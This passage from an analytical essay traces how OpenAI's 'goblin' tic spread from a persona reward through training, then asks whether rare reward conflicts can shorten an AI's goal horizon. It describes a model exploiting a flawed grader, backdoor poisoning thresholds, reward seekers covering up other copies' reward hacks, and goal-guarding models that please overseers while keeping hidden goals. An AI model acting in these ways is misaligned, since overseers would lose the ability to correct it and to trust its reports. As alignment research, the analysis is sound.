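Some of the concentration may also come from what people asked about, since users who pick a nerdy personality may talk about fantasy games more than others. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the situation calls for. Wu, Li and colleagues argue there that raw counts can't identify a tic without a baseline of comparable text. OpenAI ran into this problem when it looked for other creature words and found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

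A second analysis avoids the problem by comparing reinforcement learning outputs for the same task. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. OpenAI didn't report the number of datasets or the size of the score difference.

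There were at least 21 datasets, because no fraction with a smaller denominator rounds to 76.2%. If there were exactly 21 and the reward had no overall tendency to favor the words, it would still favor them in 16 or more datasets about 1.3% of the time. Chance is a little more plausible than that figure suggests, because OpenAI singled out this reward after looking at several.

It is less clear whether the reward favored the words themselves. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and rescoring the answers, but it reports no such test. The effect on training would be similar in either case, because an update that makes a rewarded answer more likely also makes its incidental words more likely.

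### From the Nerdy prompt to other conversations

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To check whether the habit was spreading, it tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, with and without that prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

Two rates can grow by the same factor but by very different absolute amounts. Suppose the model mentions goblins in 1% of answers with the prompt and 0.01% without it. If both rates triple, the first rises by 2 percentage points and the second by 0.02.

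This is the pattern to expect if training simply made the word more likely everywhere. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. If training adds an amount d to the score of "goblin" in every context, then, as long as the word stays rare,

new rate ≈ old rate × e^d

With d = 1.1, the rate triples whether it started at 1% or 0.01%. If the model had instead learned to mention goblins only under the Nerdy prompt, the 0.01% rate would not have changed.

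The released models fit this account less neatly. According to an OpenAI chart cited in PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, goblin mentions rose from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 by 3,881% (about 40-fold) under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, but fell under Efficient and Professional.

The two findings can both be right, since the chart compares separate releases that differed in many other ways. But a uniform increase in the probability of one word can't explain why mentions fell under two personalities. The order of the personalities suggests that the habit spread most to settings that resembled the Nerdy one, much as a newly learned color word spreads mainly into answers about colors.

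Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested the spread of goblins directly, though with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They trained small open models on answers that always mentioned a goblin, with the same system prompt in every example, and then tested the models under other prompts. How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt:

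| Training | Goblin mentions under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant" | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Persona prompts (average of three) | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt first, then persona prompts | 72.8% | 68.0% |

A related run used the opening sentence of OpenAI's own Nerdy prompt as the training prompt. The mention rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others, so the habit was mostly limited to the training prompt. This shows that transfer was not inevitable. Similarly, misbehavior learned from diluted bad examples mostly stayed tied to a cue.

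The last row of the table may be closer to OpenAI's situation. Training without a system prompt had taught the model to mention goblins in about 46% of answers under the other prompts. Further training under persona prompts alone then raised this to 68%. In a model without the habit, the same training had almost no effect outside its own prompt. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to a default persona that influences the model's behavior under every prompt. In their account, behavior spreads if training changes that persona, and earlier training can bring other personas closer to the default one.

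ChatGPT probably had a weak form of the habit before GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist (2026), a language blog, found goblins and gremlins in the writer's own chats going back to around the release of GPT-4o, and OpenAI says the pattern may have started earlier than it first noticed. However, the model in the experiment had an extreme form of the habit, already mentioning goblins in almost half its answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether occasional mentions would have the same effect.

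Zhao and colleagues also observed a behavior spreading beyond the condition in which it was rewarded in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader, which accepted a solution if the model supplied its own test function and that function ran without an error. Every training prompt described the model as an expert Python programmer. After 200 updates, the model exploited the flaw in 49.8% of its answers with that prompt and in 41.8% with no system prompt. With a prompt instructing it not to exploit the grader, the rate was 53.6%.

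This is better evidence of transfer than the goblin case, because the researchers could compare the trained model with the original, which never used the trick. But the programmer prompt calls for ordinary competent work, so it is presumably much closer to the model's default behavior than a playful mentor prompt is.

### Reused answers

OpenAI describes a second way for the habit to spread. Developers often fine-tune a model on answers that an earlier model wrote, because good answers are expensive to write by hand. If some of those answers mention goblins, the next model learns the word directly, without any reward or the Nerdy prompt. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin", and other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

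In an invented example, a model mentions goblins in 0.1% of its ordinary answers. The developer trains it with a reward for nerdiness, and transfer from that training triples the rate. The developer then collects 100,000 ordinary answers and fine-tunes the next model on them. Copying is imperfect, so the new model mentions goblins at only 80% of the rate in its data. The developer repeats this twice more with the same reward:

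| Round | Rate after reward training | Goblin answers among 100,000 reused | Starting rate of the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30% | 300 | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.72% | 720 | 0.58% |
| 3 | 1.73% | 1,728 | 1.38% |

Without reuse, each new model would start at 0.1% and end at 0.3%. With reuse, each round multiplies the starting rate by 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. The signal starts as a slight preference in the scores of one kind of episode, but by the third round more than 1,700 fine-tuning examples train the model to use the word in ordinary conversations. The naive frequency estimate is based on a fixed share of training, but here the signal's share grows because the signal has already had an effect.

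The habit depends on the reward as much as on the copying. If the developer dropped the reward and only reused answers, each round would multiply the habit's rate by 0.8, and the habit would slowly die out. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports experiments consistent with this. When researchers repeatedly trained a fresh model to imitate the previous one's outputs, traits mostly did not grow stronger, because each copy lost some of their strength.

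Traits could grow when the researchers instead used preference training and continued from the same model each time, pushing it toward its predecessor's behavior and away from the original's. Restarting from the original model in each cycle stopped the growth. These small experiments used single-turn prompts, so they only roughly indicate what happens in a company's full training process. They suggest that reuse alone would not have made the goblin metaphors more common, and that something had to keep favoring them, such as the Nerdy reward or a selection step that kept the most playful answers.

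### The fixes, and why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward signal that favored creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words.

Goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped after OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting, but this could have happened without any change to the model's weights. If Nerdy responses accounted for 66.7% of mentions, and their users switched to other settings and got mentions at the average rate for everyone else, the switch alone would cut mentions by about 66%.

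The changes to training came too late for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction in full. OpenAI also published a command that removes it for users who want the model to mention goblins again.

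A word filter works well for a tic made up of particular words, but it would be less reliable for habits that leave no obvious trace in the training text. For example, a search for German words would not have found the lists of numbers that led Clarke and colleagues' model to answer in German.

Zhao and colleagues tried instead to prevent the spread during training by penalizing the model when its answers without a system prompt drifted from the original model's. When they taught Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the helpful-assistant prompt, the penalty cut mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt stayed at about 60%. In the programming experiment, the penalty reduced exploitation of the grader to at most 0.2% under each of the four prompts they compared, including the training prompt, and largely preserved the gains in accuracy. They suspect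 the penalty kept the model from trying the exploit often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

### Other possible causes

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and some evidence for the habit itself comes from outside the company. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written just before OpenAI published its account, quotes the model-comparison site Arena as confirming the trend in its own traffic, where no instruction suppressed mentions of the creatures.

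In the post's own tests, GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins in none of ten answers about fantasy and adventure, and GPT-5.2 was the model most likely to choose "goblin" as its favorite word beginning with g and ending with n. The writer took these results as evidence against a cause in training on human feedback, then added a note conceding that OpenAI's account pointed to that cause. Ten answers are too few to detect a rare behavior. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, a set of ten will contain no mention about 90% of the time.

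The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the habit is observational, so it is weaker than the evidence for the habit itself. OpenAI did not report training a model without the Nerdy reward to see whether the goblins still appeared. Goblin metaphors rose in parallel with and without the Nerdy prompt, which is consistent with transfer, but another reward for a lively style could also have raised both rates. The audit makes this less likely because the Nerdy reward stood out from the other signals, though several weaker preferences might still have contributed.

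The feedback loop makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the original reward. GPT-5.5 could have learned the habit from its own reinforcement learning, from older models' answers in its fine-tuning data, or from both. Separating these effects would take four training runs, one for each combination of including or omitting the reward and the reused goblin answers. These runs would be expensive at the scale of a commercial model, but a developer could try them on a small one.

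The programming experiment gives cleaner evidence than OpenAI's case that a reward for one situation can shape behavior in others, since it had a known reward and researchers could compare the trained model with its starting point. *the goblins are the paperclips*, an essay published the week after OpenAI's account, instead calls OpenAI's case the cleanest evidence yet. OpenAI's case adds a probable example of the same effect happening by accident in a real product and lasting through several releases.

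The essay also argues that people noticed the leak only because it was a single, searchable noun, and that less visible leaks are probably more common. That seems likely, although nobody has counted them. Because the leak involved only one word, it also provides limited evidence about a model's goals. A model can mention goblins more often just by giving the word a higher score where a metaphor would fit, without any change in what the model is trying to achieve.

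## Whether a rare reward conflict would shorten a goal horizon

Several earlier findings give reason to take rare reward conflicts seriously. Souly and colleagues installed a simple backdoor with about 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text surrounded them, so a thousand conflicts might be enough even if they occurred in only one in 10,000 episodes. A lone failure among successful attempts gets an unusually large advantage, so a conflict may also count for more than an ordinary episode. And 90 biographical answers could give GPT-4.1 Hitler's persona because the model had already learned about the person they described. Similarly, if a model already has a concept like "only the current task matters", a small change to how it uses that concept could fit every conflict at once.

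Each step of this argument has some support. But none of the experiments tested goals, and the way developers train models weakens some of the steps.

### Count or share

The number of poisoned examples predicted whether the attack succeeded in the backdoor experiments, but Gu and colleagues' small models learned almost nothing from 3,000 exposures to each biography. The number of examples seems to be the better guide when every example teaches the same thing and other training doesn't compete with it.

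Ordinary episodes probably do little to counteract the effect of reward conflicts, because a short and a long goal horizon usually earn the same reward in them. They may even help shorten the horizon. Carlsmith points out that a model with a beyond-episode goal risks wasting effort on consequences that training never scores. A model that uses part of its reasoning to think about next year has less left for the current task, so many ordinary episodes may contain a very weak conflict. The effect would often be too small to matter, since a few wasted sentences seldom turn a right answer into a wrong one.

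It's less clear that all conflicts teach the same thing. If a model learns one rule from a thousand conflicts, it has a thousand examples of that rule, but if it learns a separate exception for each of 20 kinds of conflict, it has an average of 50 examples of each.

### How many conflicts carry a signal

Suppose a reinforcement learning run covers ten million tasks, the model attempts each task eight times, and one task in 10,000 contains a reward conflict. That makes 1,000 conflicts. Each one changes the weights only if some of the eight attempts sacrifice reward and others don't. If the model acts on its long-term goal in a fraction q of attempts, the chance that a group contains at least one such attempt is

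1 − (1 − q)^8

The chance that all eight attempts do so is negligible at these rates:

| Attempts that act on the long-term goal (q) | Groups with at least one | Conflicts with a signal, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | about 570 |
| 1% | 7.7% | about 77 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 8 |

A model that has a long-term goal but rarely acts on it therefore gets almost no correction.

Even 570 is too high, because q falls as training corrects the model. A lone failure in a group of eight always has the same advantage, so each one might lower q by roughly the same fraction. If that fraction is a tenth and q starts at 10%, only about 40 of the 1,000 conflicts carry a signal, and q ends near 0.1%. If the fraction is a hundredth, about 210 conflicts carry a signal, and q ends near 1.2%. Stronger corrections make later failures rarer, so fewer conflicts carry a signal, and some of the behavior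 remains in both cases.

Nobody has measured how many examples it takes to change a model's goals, and the backdoor results offer only a suggestive comparison for these counts. In those results, 250 poisoned documents worked and 100 didn't. By that standard, 570 conflicts would be enough and eight would be far too few. But a poisoned document spells out the behavior to learn, while a group of eight pass-or-fail scores contains at most eight bits of information, and the failures only show what to avoid. The backdoor threshold also varied with the learning rate and was far higher for the more complex behavior that Hu and colleagues tested.

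### How Adam treats a rare push

Developers usually train language models with the Adam optimizer or something similar. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced a rule that sets the step for each weight separately:

step = α × m / √v

Here α is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradient, and v is a running average of the squared gradient. (The full rule also corrects both averages early in training and adds a tiny constant to the denominator.)

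Suppose a weight gets a gradient of size G when an update includes a conflict with a signal, and zero otherwise. If this happens in a fraction p of updates, then m averages p × G and v averages p × G², so

average step ≈ α × pG / √(pG²) = α × √p

A weight that gets the same push at every update moves by α each time. If each update covers 100 tasks, a conflict in one task out of 10,000 affects one update in 100. If all of those conflicts carry a signal, the weight moves a tenth as fast as one with a constant push, not a hundredth as fast, as frequency alone would suggest.

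The square-root relationship holds only while conflicts are frequent compared with Adam's averaging window. The average v mostly reflects the last 1/(1 − β₂) updates, where β₂ sets how slowly v decays. This window is 1,000 updates at Kingma and Ba's default of 0.999 and 20 updates at 0.95. When conflicts are much further apart, v decays almost to zero before the next one. Each conflict then moves the weight by a fixed total of about 32α at the default settings, or 6α with β₂ = 0.95. Influence is again proportional to the number of conflicts, but with a larger constant.

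For a run of 100,000 updates at the default settings, the formula gives roughly these results:

| Conflicts with a signal | Share of updates | Average step, relative to a constant push |
|---|---|---|
| 570 | 0.57% | 7% |
| 77 | 0.077% | 2% |
| 8 | 0.008% | 0.25% |

For a weight that only conflicts affect, Adam would therefore make rare conflicts 13 to 32 times as influential as the naive estimate suggests.

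Results on rare words are good evidence that the choice of optimizer matters. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text. Plain gradient descent made little or no progress on rare words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency. They found the same contrast with images. They added about 10,000 new classes, with five images each, to ten common classes of handwritten digits, and plain gradient descent learned almost nothing about the rare half of the data.

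A rare word has some weights of its own in the model's output layer. Kunstner and colleagues explain their result with a simplified model in which each class has separate weights. A goal horizon probably has no separate weights, because the weights a model uses to plan for next year are presumably also used to plan the next ten steps of a coding task.

When common tasks push a shared weight back and forth with gradients of typical size s, v averages about s² + pG², and the gain shrinks as s grows. With p = 1/100 again, the average step falls from 10% of α to 7% if s is a tenth of G, and to 1%, the naive estimate, if s equals G.

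Adam can give a rare signal less influence than plain gradient descent would if the common tasks all push slightly against it. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) constructs a case with one large gradient every three steps and two small ones in the opposite direction. The large gradient outweighs the two small ones combined, so the weight should move in its direction. But with a very short memory, Adam shrinks the large gradient to about the size of a small one, and the weight moves the wrong way.

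Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, analyzed a more realistic version of this problem. A rare token gets a large upward push when it occurs and a small downward push at every other step. Under plain gradient descent, these balance when the model's probability for the token matches its true frequency. Under RMSProp, which is roughly Adam without momentum, the model settles at a lower probability. If the token appears at regular intervals, the ratio of the two is approximately

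κ / (2 × (e^(κ/2) − 1))

where κ is the gap between occurrences divided by the optimizer's memory, 1/(1 − β₂). For a token that appears once every 100 updates, the ratio is 0.975 with β₂ = 0.999 but only 0.22 with β₂ = 0.95. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help. In simulations with random gaps the bias was larger still, and in one run the ratio was about 0.03 where the formula gave 0.22. Adam itself behaved similarly.

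If most episodes slightly favor a longer horizon, Adam could give rare conflicts less influence than their share of episodes. Other optimizers may treat them differently. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Muon, a newer optimizer, learned rare facts better than Adam. Muon rescales the update to each weight matrix as a whole so that every independent direction in it has about the same size, which keeps common facts from dominating.

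Adam also weakens the argument from surprise. As Kingma and Ba note, multiplying all of a weight's gradients by the same factor leaves its steps unchanged, because m and √v grow by that same factor. If only conflicts affect a weight, its steps are the same whether their advantages are all −1 or all −2.65. Larger advantages do matter for a weight that other examples also affect, but there the gain from rarity has mostly disappeared. The effects of surprise and rarity therefore can't simply be multiplied.

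Gradient clipping also limits how much a surprising example can change a model. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the training program shrinks any gradient that exceeds a set length without changing its direction. Clipping would rarely affect a lone conflict. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a full record of pretraining a small model, reports that clipping affected only 0.16% of updates after the early phase. The limit was 1.0 and the median length was 0.13, so a conflict would be clipped only if it made the whole batch's gradient nearly eight times as long as usual. Some training programs also skip updates when the gradient is far too long, so the model learns nothing from the most extreme surprises. The program in *OPEN-1B* skipped five updates whenever the length exceeded 5, which happened twice in 80,957 steps.

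### What the model would learn

Suppose enough conflicts do carry a signal, and the model stops sacrificing reward in them. It may have stopped caring about what happens after the episode. It may have learned an exception for situations it recognizes, such as confession prompts. Or it may be goal-guarding, and still have the long-term goal that it had before. All three fit the training data, but they predict different behavior elsewhere:

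| What the model learned | New kind of conflict, in training | New kind of conflict, when the model believes training is over |
|---|---|---|
| A shorter horizon | Takes the reward | Takes the reward |
| An exception for familiar conflicts | May sacrifice reward | May sacrifice reward |
| Goal-guarding | Takes the reward | May sacrifice reward |

A shorter horizon is easiest to imagine in a reward seeker, a model that pursues reward for its own sake. Such a model might pursue reward only for the current episode or for every copy of itself. Pretraining text often describes an AI system as a single entity, and developers train models to have a consistent character, so a model may well start with a concept of itself that includes every copy. Narrowing its goal to reward in the current episode would still leave reward as the target, and might take only a small change to the weights.

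A reward seeker would also more often have reason to act on its long-term goal. Covering up another copy's reward hack is easy and could soon further that goal. A model whose goal is to fill the world with paperclips can hardly make progress during training, so it has little reason to give up reward. In the calculation above, q might be 10% for the reward seeker and far below 0.1% for the paperclip model. Rare conflicts would then correct the reward seeker but leave a more alien goal almost unchanged.

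However, small training steps might not be able to change a goal's horizon. Carlsmith thinks a goal with a time limit may be close to an otherwise identical goal without one, but doubts that gradient descent can always get from one to the other, since every small step has to improve reward. Carlsmith was asking whether training could lengthen a horizon, but the same doubt applies to shortening one.

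A gradual route does exist if the model weighs later outcomes against current reward. Suppose it gives later outcomes a weight w and sacrifices an amount c of current reward for a later benefit b only when

w × b > c

In Carlsmith's example, where an agent takes 1 point or gives 10 to the next day's agent, a model takes the point if w, the weight it gives to the next day's reward, is below 0.1. Training can push w down to about that level, but a model with w = 0.09 already earns the full reward, and it would still give up 1 point now for 12 points later. Conflicts therefore teach a model to refuse the particular trades they offer, which is weaker than teaching it not to care about later reward. Bringing w close to zero would take conflicts in which giving up a small reward now brings a very large one later, and those may be the rarest of all.

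The evidence for an exception is mixed, because ordinary episodes don't penalize a short horizon the way good examples penalized bad behavior in Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures. An exception is more likely with a confession prompt, which contains an obvious cue, than in a shared codebase, where a conflict looks much like normal work.

A model might also change what it believes instead of what it wants. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, discusses "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own reward in an isolated setting to see what it does. Training against bad behavior in these tests might simply teach the model that such offers are fake. Similarly, training on reward conflicts could teach a model that covering for other copies never works. It would then stop doing so, but its goal horizon would be unchanged.

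Goal-guarding requires more of a model, which has to understand how training would change it, plan how to prevent the change, and carry out the plan nearly every time. A reward seeker already has to understand how developers score it, so it may have some of the necessary understanding. But a model that mainly wants reward in the next few days has little reason to protect its goals from a change that takes longer. A model that only vaguely understands itself may drift toward the narrower goal before it learns to resist.

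Once a model guards its goals reliably, conflicts have no further effect, because all eight attempts take the reward. Developers could make this worse by discarding models that visibly misbehave, because a goal-guarding model is more likely to pass their tests. Redwood Research similarly worries that selecting against visible reward seekers could leave models that seek influence in less noticeable ways. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* lists whether reward seeking makes a model harder to align as an unsolved question, and suggests the strongest case for concern is a model that pleases its overseers now to achieve something else later.

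One tentative forecast from 2026, for models that companies might deploy in the near future, gives these probabilities:

| Kind of reward seeker | Probability |
|---|---|
| Wants reward only on the current episode | 55% |
| Wants reward beyond the episode and doesn't goal-guard | 20% |
| Wants reward beyond the episode and goal-guards | 25% |

The percentages are shares of reward seekers only, so they exclude models that want paperclips or simply want to follow instructions. They also don't estimate how much effect a rare conflict has. The 55% is based partly on the view that near-future models won't be very good at goal-guarding and that their sense of self is easy to change. It also assumes that training episodes will interact to some extent, for instance because several copies work on the same code. If conflicts stay as rare as one in 10,000 tasks, the 55% is harder to justify, and more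 of the probability should probably go to models that keep a beyond-episode goal without having to guard it.

### Conflicts before the model understands training

Goal-guarding is impossible for a model that doesn't know it is in training. Carlsmith therefore sees an opportunity before a model gains situational awareness, an understanding of its own position and of how training works. Before that point, the gold-coin model would openly give up coins now to get more later, and an update could penalize that choice.

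The timing of a conflict therefore matters. Early on, q is high and a failure reveals the real goal, but later conflicts may carry no signal even if they are much more common. Developers can also add conflicts deliberately. In a run of ten million tasks, making 1% of them conflicts would supply 100,000 instead of the natural 1,000.

Carlsmith lists several obstacles to relying on this. Developers may not think of every long-term goal that correlates with high reward, so they may not build the conflicts that would expose those goals. They may also not know when situational awareness begins. A model trained to predict text has already learned a lot about how developers train AI systems, so it may become situationally aware as soon as it applies that knowledge to itself. For language models, that could leave little or no time between the start of reinforcement learning and the point where goal-guarding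 becomes possible. A model may also form its long-term goals after that point, perhaps by reflecting on a mixture of impulses and deciding which goals to pursue.

Rare conflicts are still most likely to shorten a goal horizon early in training. If a model has a vague, unlimited goal and doesn't know it is being trained, several hundred varied corrections might narrow that goal. This is much less likely for a model that already understands its training, has a goal it can't pursue during training, and meets a conflict once in 10,000 tasks.

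### Rare signals that lengthen the horizon

If models learn a lot from rare signals, that applies equally to signals that favor long-term goals. Suppose n₁ conflicts each push toward a shorter horizon by g₁, n₂ other episodes each push toward a longer one by g₂, and sample efficiency multiplies both effects by k. The net push toward a shorter horizon is

k × (n₁ × g₁ − n₂ × g₂)

A larger k makes the result bigger but doesn't change its direction. Whether a thousand conflicts would shorten a goal horizon therefore depends partly on how many episodes lengthen it.

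Training could include quite a few examples that encourage long-term goals. Carlsmith imagines a company that trains a model to maximize long-term profit by immediately rewarding decisions that look good for the business in the long run. Actually caring about long-term profit might be the best way to earn that reward. Carlsmith also suggests that safety training already teaches models to consider distant outcomes, for example by training them to refuse help with a bomb even if it wouldn't go off for decades. But a model could learn to refuse without caring about the explosion, just as it could learn to confess without losing interest in the future.

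Developers can also reverse a reward conflict by changing which actions share a reward. Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, which may include work from many separate transcripts. Helping another copy of the model on the same codebase lowers a copy's reward if each is scored separately, but raises it if they all share one score. With a shared score, the model learns to optimize for a larger stretch of work. This makes the episode longer but doesn't yet give the model a goal that extends beyond it.

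Developers may also select for long-term behavior without intending to. Carlsmith describes training 1,000 game-playing agents through 100 games each and keeping the one that does best in the last game. The winner could be an agent that sacrificed earlier games to prepare for that one, even though the updates after each game discouraged the sacrifice. This selection is probably much weaker than gradient descent, but it acts on whole models, so it can favor long-term behavior even if no single update does.

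Reinforcement learning may also favor the signals that lengthen a goal horizon, since rewarded behavior can spread quickly while corrections fade. In the training on one math problem, a rare answer spread quickly once it was rewarded. If planning for later episodes happened to score well, a model could start doing it much more often after only a few successes, and conflicts that penalize it might leave some of the habit in place.
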